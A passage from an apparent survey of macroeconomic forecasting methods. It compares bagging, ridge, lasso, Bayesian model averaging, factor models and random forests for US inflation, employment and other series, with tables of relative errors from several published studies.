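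Because the two approaches use the predictors differently, their errors may differ enough to make averaging the forecasts worthwhile. If two forecasts have the same MSE and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the MSE of their average is (1+ρ)/2 times as large. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the MSE by 5%, and a correlation of 0.98 by only 1%. A forecast encompassing test checks whether one forecast contains information that the other lacks, in which case some weighted average should be better than either.

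Rapach and Strauss (2012), in *Forecasting US state-level employment growth*, extended the comparison to all 50 states. Bagging, forecast combination and factor models each consistently reduced MSE by a sizable amount relative to an autoregression. Encompassing tests led them to consider merging the three approaches. Fifty series are much better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because a national recession reduces employment in nearly every state at once.

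Recessions affect employment so much that the choice of evaluation period can decide the result. *Forecasting US employment growth using forecast combining methods* therefore examines the last decade of its sample and five periods centred on the last five US recessions. A method that does well only outside recessions is of limited use for predicting when employment will fall.

Better predictors may also matter more than better shrinkage. *In search of a job* (Borup and Schütte, 2019) forecasts US employment growth over 2004 to 2018 from 173 series on job-related Google searches. Its best model had an out-of-sample R² between 26% and 59% at horizons from one month to a year, far higher than benchmarks that used many macroeconomic and financial predictors. However, the period contains only one recession, which was exceptionally deep.

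### How much one series can settle

Inoue and Kilian evaluate monthly forecasts from 1983 to 2003, but the twelve-month outcomes overlap, so the evaluation contains only about 20 non-overlapping twelve-month periods.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the resulting comparisons are. Suppose there are N independent errors from each of two equally accurate methods, the errors are normally distributed, and the two methods' errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the relative MSE is then approximately

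√[4(1−ρ²)/N]

For N = 20 and ρ = 0.9, this standard error is about 0.20, or about 0.10 for relative RMSE. The lasso's 3% advantage over a single factor in RMSE is well within one standard error, and even the 14% disadvantage of the least accurate method is not clearly outside the margin of error. The factor model's 20% advantage over the autoregression is about two standard errors. These data can therefore support the claim that some many-predictor methods beat an autoregression in that period, but they aren't enough to rank the methods.

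The same uncertainty applies to claims that the Phillips curve stopped working. In their survey, Stock and Watson discuss a 2006 study in which Clark and McCracken used the bootstrap to check how much relative RMSEs could vary by chance. The period from 1990 to 2003 provided only 14 non-overlapping observations for four-quarter forecasts. Clark and McCracken concluded that much of the poor performance of activity-based forecasts could have occurred even if the Phillips curve had been stable.

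More recent methods have the same limit. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* evaluates inflation forecasts at 36 dates. Two quarters ahead, the out-of-sample R² of the paper's selection method was about one percentage point below that of MCP, a relative of the lasso that shrinks large coefficients less. The paper's method used about one predictor on average, while MCP used between four and five. A gap this small over 36 dates doesn't justify preferring either forecast, and because such different models were similarly accurate, the results give little guidance about which predictors matter.

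Large failures can still be visible in a single series. At the twelve-month horizon, Stock and Watson's bagged forecasts had an MSE at least 54% above the benchmark's for each of the nine series, and a loss that large and consistent is unlikely to be chance. Researchers need many more series to detect differences of a few per cent, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same few recessions.

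## Comparisons across many macroeconomic series

Stock and Watson (2012) compared bagging with other methods on 143 US series. Two other studies, one with two series and one with eleven, seem to reach different conclusions, but much of the difference comes from their designs.

### 143 quarterly series

Stock and Watson's data run from the second quarter of 1960 to the end of 2008. They include 37 price series, 20 employment series and 16 components of GDP. Because 34 of the series are totals of others in the data set, only the 109 more detailed series go into the principal components. Each of the 143 then takes a turn as the target. At each forecast date the procedure is:

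1. Take the latest 100 quarters, and remove from the target and the predictors whatever the target's last four values can explain.
2. Compute the first fifty principal components of what remains of the predictors.
3. Choose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation within those 100 quarters.
4. Forecast one, two or four quarters ahead, then move forward a quarter and start again.

The forecasts cover 1985 to 2008. With fifty components and 100 quarters, n/T is one half, so OLS should forecast badly, with a lot of estimation error that shrinkage can reduce.

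Step 3 sets the threshold c for the pretest and for bagging, and the two parameters of BMA. Stock and Watson also tried a logit curve, a flexible S-shaped weight with two parameters. The table gives the median RMSE across the 143 series relative to DFM-5, the factor model with five components. The last column counts the series for which each method beat an autoregression with four lags.

| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | Series where it beats AR(4), 1 quarter |
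|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(4) | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 | – |
| OLS on all fifty | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 | 13 |
| Pretest | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 | 33 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 | 45 |
| Logit | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 | 43 |
| BMA | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 | 51 |
| DFM-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 |

One quarter ahead, the typical loss relative to DFM-5, a forecast that uses five components and no shrinkage, is 11% for OLS, 4.8% for the pretest and 2.2% for bagging. Bagging therefore avoids about four fifths of the loss from OLS and more than half of the loss from the pretest, but it still typically does slightly worse than DFM-5. It beats the autoregression for fewer than a third of the series.

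Bagging's median relative RMSE is near 1, but its losses on the worst series are larger than its gains on the best. One quarter ahead, its relative RMSE is 0.938 or lower for the best 5% of series and 1.104 or higher for the worst 5%. Even among the 45 series for which bagging beats the autoregression, its median RMSE is 0.7% above that of DFM-5.

The exact shape of the shrinkage curve matters little. Bagging and BMA succeed and fail on the same series. Across the 143 series, their RMSEs relative to AR(4) have a correlation of 0.96, compared with only 0.69 for bagging and DFM-5. Adding another parameter to the logit curve barely improved its fit. A forecaster therefore has more to gain from choosing well between shrinkage and a small factor model than from choosing among shrinkage curves.

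### Prices and the exceptions

For the 37 price series, the target is average inflation over the next one, two or four quarters minus the current quarter's inflation. The median relative RMSEs are:

| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(4) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| OLS on all fifty | 1.104 | 1.098 | 1.100 |
| Pretest | 1.033 | 1.018 | 1.035 |
| Bagging | 1.021 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
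| BMA | 1.010 | 0.992 | 0.991 |

Bagging again avoids most of the loss in accuracy from OLS, and beyond one quarter it ties with the factor model. But at every horizon, the autoregression, which uses only past inflation, has a median error 1% to 3% lower than bagging's. The comparison also leaves out Atkeson and Ohanian's rule, a tougher benchmark for inflation in these years.

Other categories look different:

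| Category | Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (7 series) | AR(4) | 1.138 | 1.235 | 1.218 |
| | Bagging | 0.989 | 1.030 | 1.049 |
| Housing (6 series) | AR(4) | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| | Bagging | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.990 |
| Inventories and orders (6 series) | AR(4) | 1.020 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| | Bagging | 0.938 | 0.972 | 1.014 |
| Wages (6 series) | AR(4) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
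| | Bagging | 1.034 | 0.994 | 1.038 |

Unemployment is the clearest case where other series help. One quarter ahead, bagging's median RMSE is about 13% below the autoregression's, and the gap is slightly larger at longer horizons. But DFM-5 does about as well or better with five components, so nearly all the gain comes from the extra data rather than from shrinkage.

The evidence for shrinkage itself is strongest for housing and inventories. For housing, even OLS on all fifty components has a lower median RMSE than DFM-5, at 0.968 one quarter ahead, so some of the later components probably contain real information about housing. Bagging also beats the autoregression for housing by about 1% at one and two quarters ahead, but does worse at four. For inventories, bagging is 8% better than the autoregression one quarter ahead and 9% worse four quarters ahead.

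These exceptions may be partly luck, since a few would be likely even if bagging had no advantage. Across 13 categories and three horizons, bagging has a lower median than both DFM-5 and AR(4) in only seven of 39 comparisons. None of the seven is at the four-quarter horizon, and only housing appears twice.

The gains from shrinkage are least robust for real wages. In cross-validation over the full sample, the shrinkage methods forecast wages in goods-producing industries two quarters ahead with a median RMSE of 0.916 to 0.934 relative to DFM-5, compared with 0.980 for the autoregression. This gain disappears in the rolling forecasts and when the cross-validation uses only data after 1985.

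### Where the weights go

The estimated weights help explain why shrinkage and DFM-5 often tie. To reduce noise in these estimates, Stock and Watson fitted the weight curves to the full sample, using 100 components. For total employment one quarter ahead, every curve gives substantial weight only to components with t statistics above about 3.2, and nearly all of these are among the first few components. The shrinkage methods therefore in effect reproduce the factor model. However, they also have to estimate which components matter, and their rolling RMSEs are 2.7% to 11.5% higher than that of DFM-5.

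The pattern of weights varies a lot across series. For about a quarter of them, BMA puts at least 90% of its squared weight on the first five components. For another quarter, it puts only about 5% there, the share that equal weights on all 100 components would give. Equal weights are often also very small. For share prices, for example, most methods multiply nearly every coefficient by 0.1 to 0.2, so the forecast is close to one that ignores the predictors.

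### Including the years before 1985

Macroeconomic series were unusually stable between the mid-1980s and 2007, and also harder to forecast with outside predictors. Stock and Watson could not run rolling forecasts for the earlier decades because the first window needs 100 quarters of data, so they compared the methods by cross-validation over 1960 to 2008.

Including the earlier years makes outside predictors look much more useful. DFM-5 beats the autoregression one quarter ahead for more than 75% of the series over the full period but, by the same measure, for only about half from 1985 to 2008. The comparison between shrinkage and DFM-5 hardly changes. The shrinkage methods' median RMSE relative to DFM-5 is slightly below 1 by full-sample cross-validation and slightly above 1 in the rolling forecasts.

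Stock and Watson argue that the true ratio probably lies between the two estimates, because cross-validation overstates the performance of shrinkage and short rolling windows understate it. Both estimates are close to 1, so the typical gain or loss from shrinkage must be small.

The argument is convincing for a forecaster who has a long sample. But in 1985 only about 100 quarters of these data existed, so the early rolling forecasts fairly represent what shrinkage could have achieved at the time. The argument also applies only to the comparison with DFM-5. It doesn't help a forecaster choose between shrinkage and an autoregression, because that comparison did change after 1985.

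### Ridge and lasso a year ahead

De Mol and colleagues forecast only two series, industrial production and consumer prices, twelve months ahead. They used 131 monthly predictors and a ten-year rolling window, so predictors outnumbered observations and OLS was impossible. Their benchmark was a random walk with drift. For prices, it forecasts that annual inflation will stay at its current rate, apart from a small average change.

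The table gives MSEs relative to this benchmark. The ridge penalty was chosen so that the regression explained half of the target's variance in the first ten years of data, and the lasso keeps ten predictors.

| Forecast | Production, 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 | Consumer prices, 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 principal components | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
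| 10 principal components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| Ridge | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Lasso | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

Over the whole period, 1971 to 2002, the gains are large. Ridge reduces the MSE for consumer prices by 38%, which is about 21% in RMSE. But the gains all come from the years before 1985. After that, every method in the table is less accurate than the random walk for both series, so the full-period average is a poor guide to accuracy before or after the change.

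Ridge did less badly than principal components when the predictors stopped helping. Its inflation forecasts varied less, with a variance 0.24 times that of actual changes in inflation, compared with 0.55 for three principal components. With a heavier penalty, ridge would have had an MSE 5% lower than the random walk's after 1985. But a forecaster in 1985 had little reason to choose that penalty, because its relative MSE up to then was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the lighter one.

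None of the three approaches is clearly best. Principal components do best over the whole period for both series, but only with the right number of components (ten for production and three for prices). Ridge and the lasso also depend on a setting, and their results in the table are among the best from the settings De Mol and colleagues tried.

### Eleven monthly series

Kim and Swanson (2014), in *Forecasting financial and macroeconomic variables using data reduction methods*, report results more favourable to shrinkage. They forecast eleven US series that the Federal Reserve watches, including unemployment, employment, consumer and producer prices, and housing starts. Their dataset contains 144 monthly series from 1960 to May 2009, and their main results are for forecasts from June 1984 onwards at horizons of one, three and twelve months. The benchmark is an autoregression with an automatically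 selected number of lags.

In some forecasts, they apply shrinkage to factors, which they call a hybrid approach. In others, they use shrinkage to select the series that go into the factors, or apply it directly to the original series. With expanding windows, hybrid models, ordinary factor models and methods that average over models each had the lowest MSE about a third of the time.

Bagging itself did less well. Kim and Swanson bagged the factors by formula, with c fixed at 1.96. Relative to the autoregression, the MSEs for the two price indices were:

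| Forecast | Consumer prices, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Producer prices, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors and past values | 0.897 | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Bagged factors | 1.129 | 1.121 | 0.973 | 1.039 | 0.987 | 1.010 |
| Ridge on factors | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 1.003 | 0.990 |
| Average of all methods | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.980 |

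Bagging beat the autoregression in 11 of the 33 combinations of series and horizon, close to its success rate in the quarterly data. It did worst for employment, where its MSE was 37% higher than the autoregression's at one month ahead and 64% higher at three months ahead.

The results against a factor model are also similar to those for the 143 series. Across the eleven targets, the median ratio of bagging's MSE to that of the factor model with past values is 1.09 one month ahead, 0.99 three months ahead and 1.01 twelve months ahead. In RMSE terms, bagging is about 4% worse at the shortest horizon and about equal at the other two.

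Kim and Swanson's headline result is more positive because they mostly report which method was best for each series, whereas Stock and Watson ask how a given method does on a typical series. Among the fourteen methods Kim and Swanson compare when shrinkage is applied to factors, six are shrinkage methods and only two are pure factor models. If all fourteen were equally good, the six shrinkage methods would together win about 43% of the time by chance, so winning a third of the time is weak evidence that shrinkage helps.

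Kim and Swanson address this problem with a reality check, which tests whether the best of many methods beats a benchmark by more than the search over methods would produce by chance. For consumer prices, the test rejects the autoregressive benchmark at the 10% level at all three horizons when the rivals are factor-based forecasts. So at least one way of using other series probably helped. But the test doesn't show which method a forecaster should have picked beforehand, and a simple average of all the methods did nearly as well as the best one.

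They also find that hybrid models had the lowest one-month-ahead error for seven of the eleven series in recessions, while averaging did better in expansions. The forecast period contains only three recessions, so this pattern may not be reliable.

### Applying shrinkage to the original series

Kim and Swanson's worst results come from bagging the 144 series directly. One month ahead, the MSE for consumer prices was 5.3 times that of the autoregression, and for employment it was nearly 14 times. The likely reason is that the bagging formula requires uncorrelated predictors. If each coefficient is estimated separately, a movement shared by fifty series enters the forecast about fifty times. These results show the risk of using the formula on correlated predictors, but they provide little evidence about bagging by resampling.

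Ridge on the original series also did badly, with a higher MSE than the elastic net (a mixture of ridge and lasso) in all 33 comparisons. For consumer prices three months ahead, the relative MSEs were 1.26 for ridge and 1.01 for the elastic net. Ridge's 26% loss suggests that its penalty was too light, because a very heavy penalty would return the autoregressive forecast and a ratio of 1. The elastic net's ratios were nearly all within 2% of 1, which suggests that it barely used the other series. These results are therefore not clear evidence for selecting a few predictors.

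### Why the three studies seem to disagree

The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | 143 quarterly series | Two series a year ahead | Eleven monthly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price target | Change from the latest quarter's inflation | Change in annual inflation | Inflation in a single month |
| Forecast period | 1985–2008 | 1971–2002 | 1984–2009 |
| Main benchmark | Five-factor model | Random walk | Autoregression |
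| Estimation window | 100 quarters | Ten years | Mainly expanding |
| Amount of shrinkage | Cross-validation at each date | Ridge penalty fixed at the start | Bagging threshold fixed at 1.96 |

The forecast period affects the results most. For consumer prices, ridge had half the random walk's MSE before 1985 and a slightly higher MSE than the random walk afterward, a change much larger than any difference between methods. The choice of benchmark has the second-largest effect. In the same quarterly forecasts, bagging does much better than OLS, about as well as a factor model, and, for prices, slightly worse than an autoregression.

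The possible percentage reduction in MSE depends on the variable being forecast. Much of a single month's inflation is noise that no method can predict, which pulls every relative MSE towards 1. Annual inflation averages out much of this noise, so a useful predictor can reduce the MSE by a larger percentage.

Tuning matters too, especially with many predictors. In Stock and Watson's earlier comparison of nine monthly series, bagging with 130 components and a fixed 5% test had 1.54 times the MSE of a simple average of small forecasts. Bagging with 50 components and a threshold chosen by cross-validation typically has an MSE about 4% higher than that of DFM-5. The two benchmarks differ, but far too little to explain the gap.

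The studies agree that, over the post-1985 period they share, no shrinkage method beats a well-chosen small factor model by a wide margin across many series. Stock and Watson conclude that fixed linear combinations of the components are unlikely to do systematically better, and that further gains will have to come from nonlinear models or from coefficients that change over time.

### Few predictors or many?

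Economists call the lasso a sparse model because it assumes that a few predictors matter and the rest can be dropped. Ridge and factor models are dense because they give every series some weight, usually a small one. If macroeconomic data clearly favoured one kind of model, that would largely decide whether to use lasso or ridge.

*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) uses the data to estimate how many predictors to include and how much to shrink their coefficients. Its prior is the same kind as in BMA, with q as the probability that a predictor belongs in the model and γ² setting the variance of the normal distribution for the non-zero coefficients. A small q means a sparse model, and a small γ² means heavy shrinkage of the non-zero coefficients. The paper treats both as unknown and puts a uniform prior on q between 0 and 1.

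Giannone and colleagues applied this method to six well-known data sets: US economic activity, growth across countries, the return on US shares over safe assets, differences in returns between shares, crime rates, and court rulings on government seizure of property. Only the crime data pointed clearly to a sparse model. In the other five, larger values of q were more likely, and models with more predictors also shrank each coefficient more. The data gave much more information about how many predictors to include and how much to shrink than about which predictors belonged. Giannone and colleagues call the belief in a short, identifiable list of predictors an "illusion of sparsity".

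Giannone and colleagues tested whether their method finds dense models whatever the truth. They used simulated data with 100 correlated predictors and 200 observations, where 5, 10 or all 100 of the predictors mattered. When the predictors together explained 25% or 50% of the target's variance, the estimates of q were close to the truth. When they explained only 5%, the method tended to find too few predictors, so it erred toward sparse models. The lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered, because it set many small but useful coefficients to zero. Giannone and colleagues also report that their model forecast better out of sample than sparse models in all six applications.

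Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, used five of the six data sets to reply to an earlier draft. They mainly object that the model hardly distinguishes zero coefficients from tiny ones. In the data on share returns over safe assets, for example, two predictors were included 46% and 44% of the time, but their coefficients were tightly clustered around zero and about as likely to be negative as positive. Counting such predictors as included makes the model look denser than it is.

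Fava and Lopes also added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The model nearly always excluded them in the crime data, with inclusion probabilities of 1.6% and 3.9%. In the data on US economic activity it included them 12% and 21% of the time, which they consider reasonable, but it did poorly on some other data sets. When they replaced the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, the model selected fewer predictors. Giannone and colleagues had tried a related change, a mixture of two normal distributions with high and low variance, and found results similar to their own.

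Fava and Lopes's reply weakens the claim that most economic data are dense, because whether the data look dense depends partly on the prior. It gives less support to using the lasso to find the true predictors, since Fava and Lopes agree that no distinct pattern of sparsity can be identified in these data. The dispute matters even less for forecasting, because coefficients of almost zero and exactly zero give almost the same forecast.

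### Sparsity depends on how the predictors are written

A more basic difficulty is that the number of non-zero coefficients depends on how the predictors are defined. Suppose inflation depends only on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. If the data set contains the gap and the short rate, one coefficient is non-zero. If it contains the two rates, both coefficients are non-zero, with equal size and opposite signs. The two data sets carry the same information, and OLS gives the same forecast from either, but the lasso generally doesn't.

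The number of non-zero coefficients can change a lot when principal components replace the original series as predictors. Giannone and colleagues give the example of a target that depends only on the first principal component. The model is sparse in the components but dense in the original series, because the first component combines all of them. They chose to study the original series, partly because economists are tempted to give economic meaning to a short list of familiar variables.

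Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard make a similar argument about how researchers code their variables. Suppose inflation is the same in every month except December, and the model has a dummy variable for every month except a baseline month. If the baseline is January, only the December coefficient is non-zero, but if it is December, all eleven coefficients are. The choice of baseline is arbitrary and does not change the OLS fit, but a method that assumes sparsity suits the January baseline much better than the December one.

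Ridge's forecast also changes if the gap between two interest rates replaces one of them, or if a series is measured in different units. But it stays the same if the principal components, left at their original variances, replace the original series. De Mol and colleagues note that the lasso lacks this property. Ridge therefore depends less than the lasso on whether the useful signal lies in single series or in their common movements.

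### Lasso or ridge

For most US macroeconomic series, the choice between the lasso and ridge makes little difference to accuracy. In De Mol and colleagues' forecasts, the lasso was slightly better for consumer prices and ridge for production. Several series can be proxies for the same common factor, so a few well-chosen ones forecast about as well as an average of all of them. This overlap also makes the lasso's choice of series unstable.

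Later work mostly supports dense methods for this kind of data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the limited use of sparse methods in macroeconomic forecasting to strong common movement among predictors. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) starts from the same idea and shows how a few hidden factors driving all the series lead to a regression with many small coefficients. It also proves that its dense method works in large samples under that structure.

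Sparse methods can do better when the predictors are less alike. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) estimates current wage growth from text indicators based on a central bank's conversations with firms. It finds that the useful signal is sparse, perhaps because most of what firms discuss has little to do with wages. *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) forecasts investment from more than 2,000 variables. Its factor models were less accurate than its sparse ones, mostly because of their forecasts for 2008 to 2014. But sparse models with similar accuracy kept anywhere from 2 to 55 variables, so even here the results don't show how many predictors mattered.

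*Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) examines the opposite approach, using many more predictors (n) than observations (T) so that the regression fits the past perfectly. Many sets of coefficients then give a perfect fit, and the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is the limit of ridge as the penalty goes to zero. The forecast error peaks when n is close to T but can fall again as n grows far beyond T.

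De Mol and colleagues' data show that a light penalty can greatly increase forecast error near that peak. With 131 predictors and 120 months, their lightest ridge penalty gave a relative MSE of 0.88 for consumer prices and 0.96 for production, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for the best penalties. A forecaster using ten years of FRED-MD data is in a similar position and needs substantial shrinkage unless they expand the set of predictors far beyond the original series.

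## Random forests and other nonlinear models for inflation

In the regressions described so far, a one-point rise in unemployment changes the inflation forecast by the same amount whether unemployment starts at 4% or 9%. Stock and Watson concluded from their 143 series that further gains would need nonlinear models, which drop this restriction, or coefficients that change over time. The random forest, which Breiman introduced in 2001, is the nonlinear model with the strongest record for inflation. It applies bagging to decision trees, so its success could come from averaging, nonlinearity, or both.

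### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree sorts past months into groups and forecasts with the average outcome in each group. A program builds the tree by trying every predictor and cut-off, then making the split that most reduces the squared errors around the two group averages. For inflation, the first split might separate months with unemployment below 5% from the rest. The program then splits each group again, perhaps on oil prices in the low-unemployment group and interest rates in the other, and continues until the groups are small. Oil prices can therefore affect the forecast when unemployment is low but not when it is high.

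A single tree is unstable, because a few unusual months can change the first split and with it every split below. A random forest reduces this instability as follows:

1. Draw months at random, with replacement, to form a new sample.
2. Grow a tree on this sample, but at each split consider only a random subset of the predictors, often a third of them.
3. Repeat several hundred times and average the forecasts.

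Without the random choice of predictors in step 2, this would be ordinary bagging. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019) use 500 trees in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* and say this is usually more than enough for a stable forecast. The main setting is the number of predictors to consider at each split.

Every forecast from a random forest is an average of past outcomes, so a forest that predicts inflation directly cannot forecast a rate above the highest in its sample.

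### Why averaging helps trees more than regressions

Suppose that each of B forecasts has variance σ² (here the variance of a forecast, not of the regression error) and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees reduces only the second term. An unlimited number of trees would remove 10% of the variance if ρ is 0.9 and 70% if ρ is 0.3.

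The formula confirms that bagging does not reduce the variance of OLS forecasts when there are few predictors relative to observations. If the full-sample forecast has variance V, resampling adds about as much again, so a forecast from one resample has variance 2V. Two such forecasts have a correlation of one half because they share the original sample. The average of many therefore has variance V, the same as the forecast without bagging.

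A tree's splits behave more like Bühlmann and Yu's yes-or-no decision. When the true mean is exactly at the cut-off, a decision based on one resample has the same variance as the original decision, because it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaging over many resamples then removes two thirds of that variance.

| | Original variance | Variance in one resample | ρ | Variance of the average |
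|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS forecast | V | 2V | 1/2 | V |
| Yes-or-no split at its cut-off | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

A forest contains thousands of splits, and at many of them the best split is only slightly better than the next. Considering only a random subset of predictors at each split further lowers ρ, the correlation between trees. If oil prices give the best first split in almost every resample, nearly all bagged trees will split on oil prices first, whereas trees in a forest often have to start with another predictor. This restriction also makes each tree a worse forecaster, so considering too few predictors at each split can raise the forest's error.

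### Why fully grown trees do not ruin the average

Forecasters often let the trees in a random forest grow until each final group contains only one or a few months. Each tree then fits its own sample almost perfectly, including the noise. A regression that fit noise this closely would forecast very poorly. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, argues that averaging the trees has nearly the same effect as pruning them, or removing the lower branches that only fit noise.

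The argument depends on the algorithm choosing each split in a tree without considering later ones, and never revising it. Useless splits lower down therefore leave the useful ones at the top unchanged. OLS estimates all its coefficients together, so adding useless predictors makes the coefficients on the useful ones less accurate. Bagging doesn't fix this, because it averages coefficients that are all less accurate than those from a smaller regression.

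The lower branches still add noise to each tree, but the noise can average out. Suppose the inflation rates in a group of 20 months differ only by noise with variance s². The best forecast for another such month is the group average, which has an expected squared error of 1.05s². A fully grown tree keeps splitting until it forecasts from a single month, in effect chosen at random, and its expected squared error is 2s². If different trees use different months at random, the average over many trees approaches the group average. The forecaster then gets the benefit of pruning without knowing where the useful splits end.

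Goulet Coulombe illustrates the difference using linear models with 100 observations, 10 useful predictors and a growing number of useless ones. One method adds predictors one at a time and never revises earlier coefficients, just as a tree never revises its earlier splits. Averaging keeps this method's error low no matter how many useless predictors are available. Bagged OLS does far worse, even when there are so many predictors that it fits the data perfectly.

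Real forests only approximate this result because their trees reuse the same months. Goulet Coulombe treats how close the approximation is as an empirical question and calls it "surprisingly close". Under this argument, early splits are also protected only from the effects of later ones. With a few hundred months and more than a hundred predictors, some early splits will themselves be due to chance.

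### A forest against linear methods, 1990 to 2015

The most influential evidence for forests comes from *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, by Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues. The figures here are from the working paper. The study used 122 monthly FRED-MD series from 1960 to 2015, as revised by January 2016, to forecast US consumer price inflation for the 312 months from 1990 to 2015. The estimation window was about 30 years for forecasts up to 2000 and about 41 years after that. The study forecast inflation in each of the next 12 months and total inflation over all 12, making 13 horizons.

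One of the rivals was complete subset regression, which Graham Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2013. It runs a regression on every subset of k predictors and averages the forecasts. With 20 predictors and k = 4, there are 4,845 regressions. Each predictor appears in a fifth of them, so if the predictors are uncorrelated, averaging multiplies every OLS coefficient by 0.2. In that case the method shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor, as ridge does.

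The table gives RMSEs relative to a random walk. The trend-and-noise model is a univariate benchmark that separates a slow-moving trend in inflation from temporary noise and lets the volatility of both change over time.

| Forecast | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Twelve-month total | Average of 13 horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.737 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.762 |
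| Lasso | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.780 |
| Bagged linear regression | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.795 |
| Trend-and-noise model | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| Complete subset regression | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.818 |
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.834 |
| Factor model | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.835 |

The forest had the lowest RMSE at nine of the 13 horizons. Its RMSE was only about 2% below that of ridge when averaged over the 12 single-month horizons, but about 14% below for the twelve-month total.

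Similarly, bagged linear regression was only about 1% better than an autoregression for single months, but for the twelve-month total its RMSE was a third lower and it beat every other linear method.

Differences between the methods are probably clearer in the yearly total because monthly noise largely cancels over a year, while an error in the general level of inflation accumulates. A forecast that is 0.05 percentage points too high every month is 0.6 points too high over the year.

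The twelve-month results are also less certain, because 26 years contain only 26 non-overlapping outcomes. The rough formula used earlier for US inflation, again assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' errors, gives a standard error of about 0.09 for a relative RMSE. The forest's lead over ridge is between one and two standard errors. Ridge also stayed in Medeiros and colleagues' model confidence sets at every horizon, even though they used the 50% level, which excludes methods more readily than the usual 90%. The evidence that the forest beats the univariate benchmarks is stronger. In pairwise tests of squared errors, the forest was more accurate than the random walk, the autoregression and the trend-and-noise model at all 13 horizons, with p-values below 0.08.

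### Averaging or nonlinearity?

Medeiros and colleagues built two hybrid models to find out why the forest did well. The first was a linear regression on the variables the forest selected. The second was a forest restricted to the variables chosen by the adaptive lasso, a version of the lasso that penalises some coefficients more than others.

| Forecast | Variables chosen by | Form | 1 month | Twelve-month total | Average of 13 horizons |
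|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Forest | Nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.737 |
| Lasso–forest hybrid | Adaptive lasso | Nonlinear | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.751 |
| Forest–linear hybrid | Forest | Linear | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.767 |
| Adaptive lasso | Adaptive lasso | Linear | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.783 |

Going from the linear to the nonlinear form lowers the average RMSE by about 4% with either set of variables. Using the forest's variables instead of the lasso's lowers it by about 2% with either form. The linear hybrid is the best of the four models one month ahead, so nonlinearity doesn't help at that horizon. Nearly all the benefit of nonlinearity comes at longer horizons, especially for the twelve-month total.

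The study includes no single tree, so it cannot show how much averaging adds to trees. But averaging linear regressions was not enough to match the forest. Bagged regression and complete subset regression, which both use averaging, had higher errors than ridge. Jackknife model averaging, which chooses weights for many linear regressions by leaving out observations, did worst of the methods with many predictors, at 0.870. The most likely explanation is that averaging makes trees stable enough to use, and their nonlinear form accounts for most of the forest's lead over linear methods.

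Economic theory gives some reasons to expect nonlinearity. Medeiros and colleagues note that the link between employment and inflation depends on how much spare capacity the economy has. Firms also put off hiring when they are uncertain, so they react less to interest rates. But we can't tell from the forest which of these effects its forecasts reflect. Its lead was larger in recessions, as both explanations suggest, but only 34 of the 312 months were in recessions, and the differences in those months were not statistically significant.

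### Splitting the gains four ways

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of nonlinearity across several series. They forecast US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates, at horizons from 1 to 24 months, over 1980 to 2017. Their models differ in four features: nonlinearity, the type of shrinkage, the method of tuning, and the loss function used in estimation. They convert each squared error into an out-of-sample R²,

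R² = 1 − (squared forecast error)/(average squared deviation of the target from its mean)

and regress it on the features of the model that made the forecast, comparing only forecasts of the same series, horizon and date. Each coefficient estimates how much a feature adds to R² when the rest of the model stays the same.

- *Nonlinearity* helped in nearly every case, by up to 23 percentage points of R², and more at longer horizons.
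- *Shrinkage* was on average no better than a factor model. Methods that select a few predictors lost as much as 20 points.
- *Tuning* mattered little. Cross-validation on random parts of the sample did about as well as a standard information criterion. Tuning on only the latest quarter of the sample cost a little over one point.
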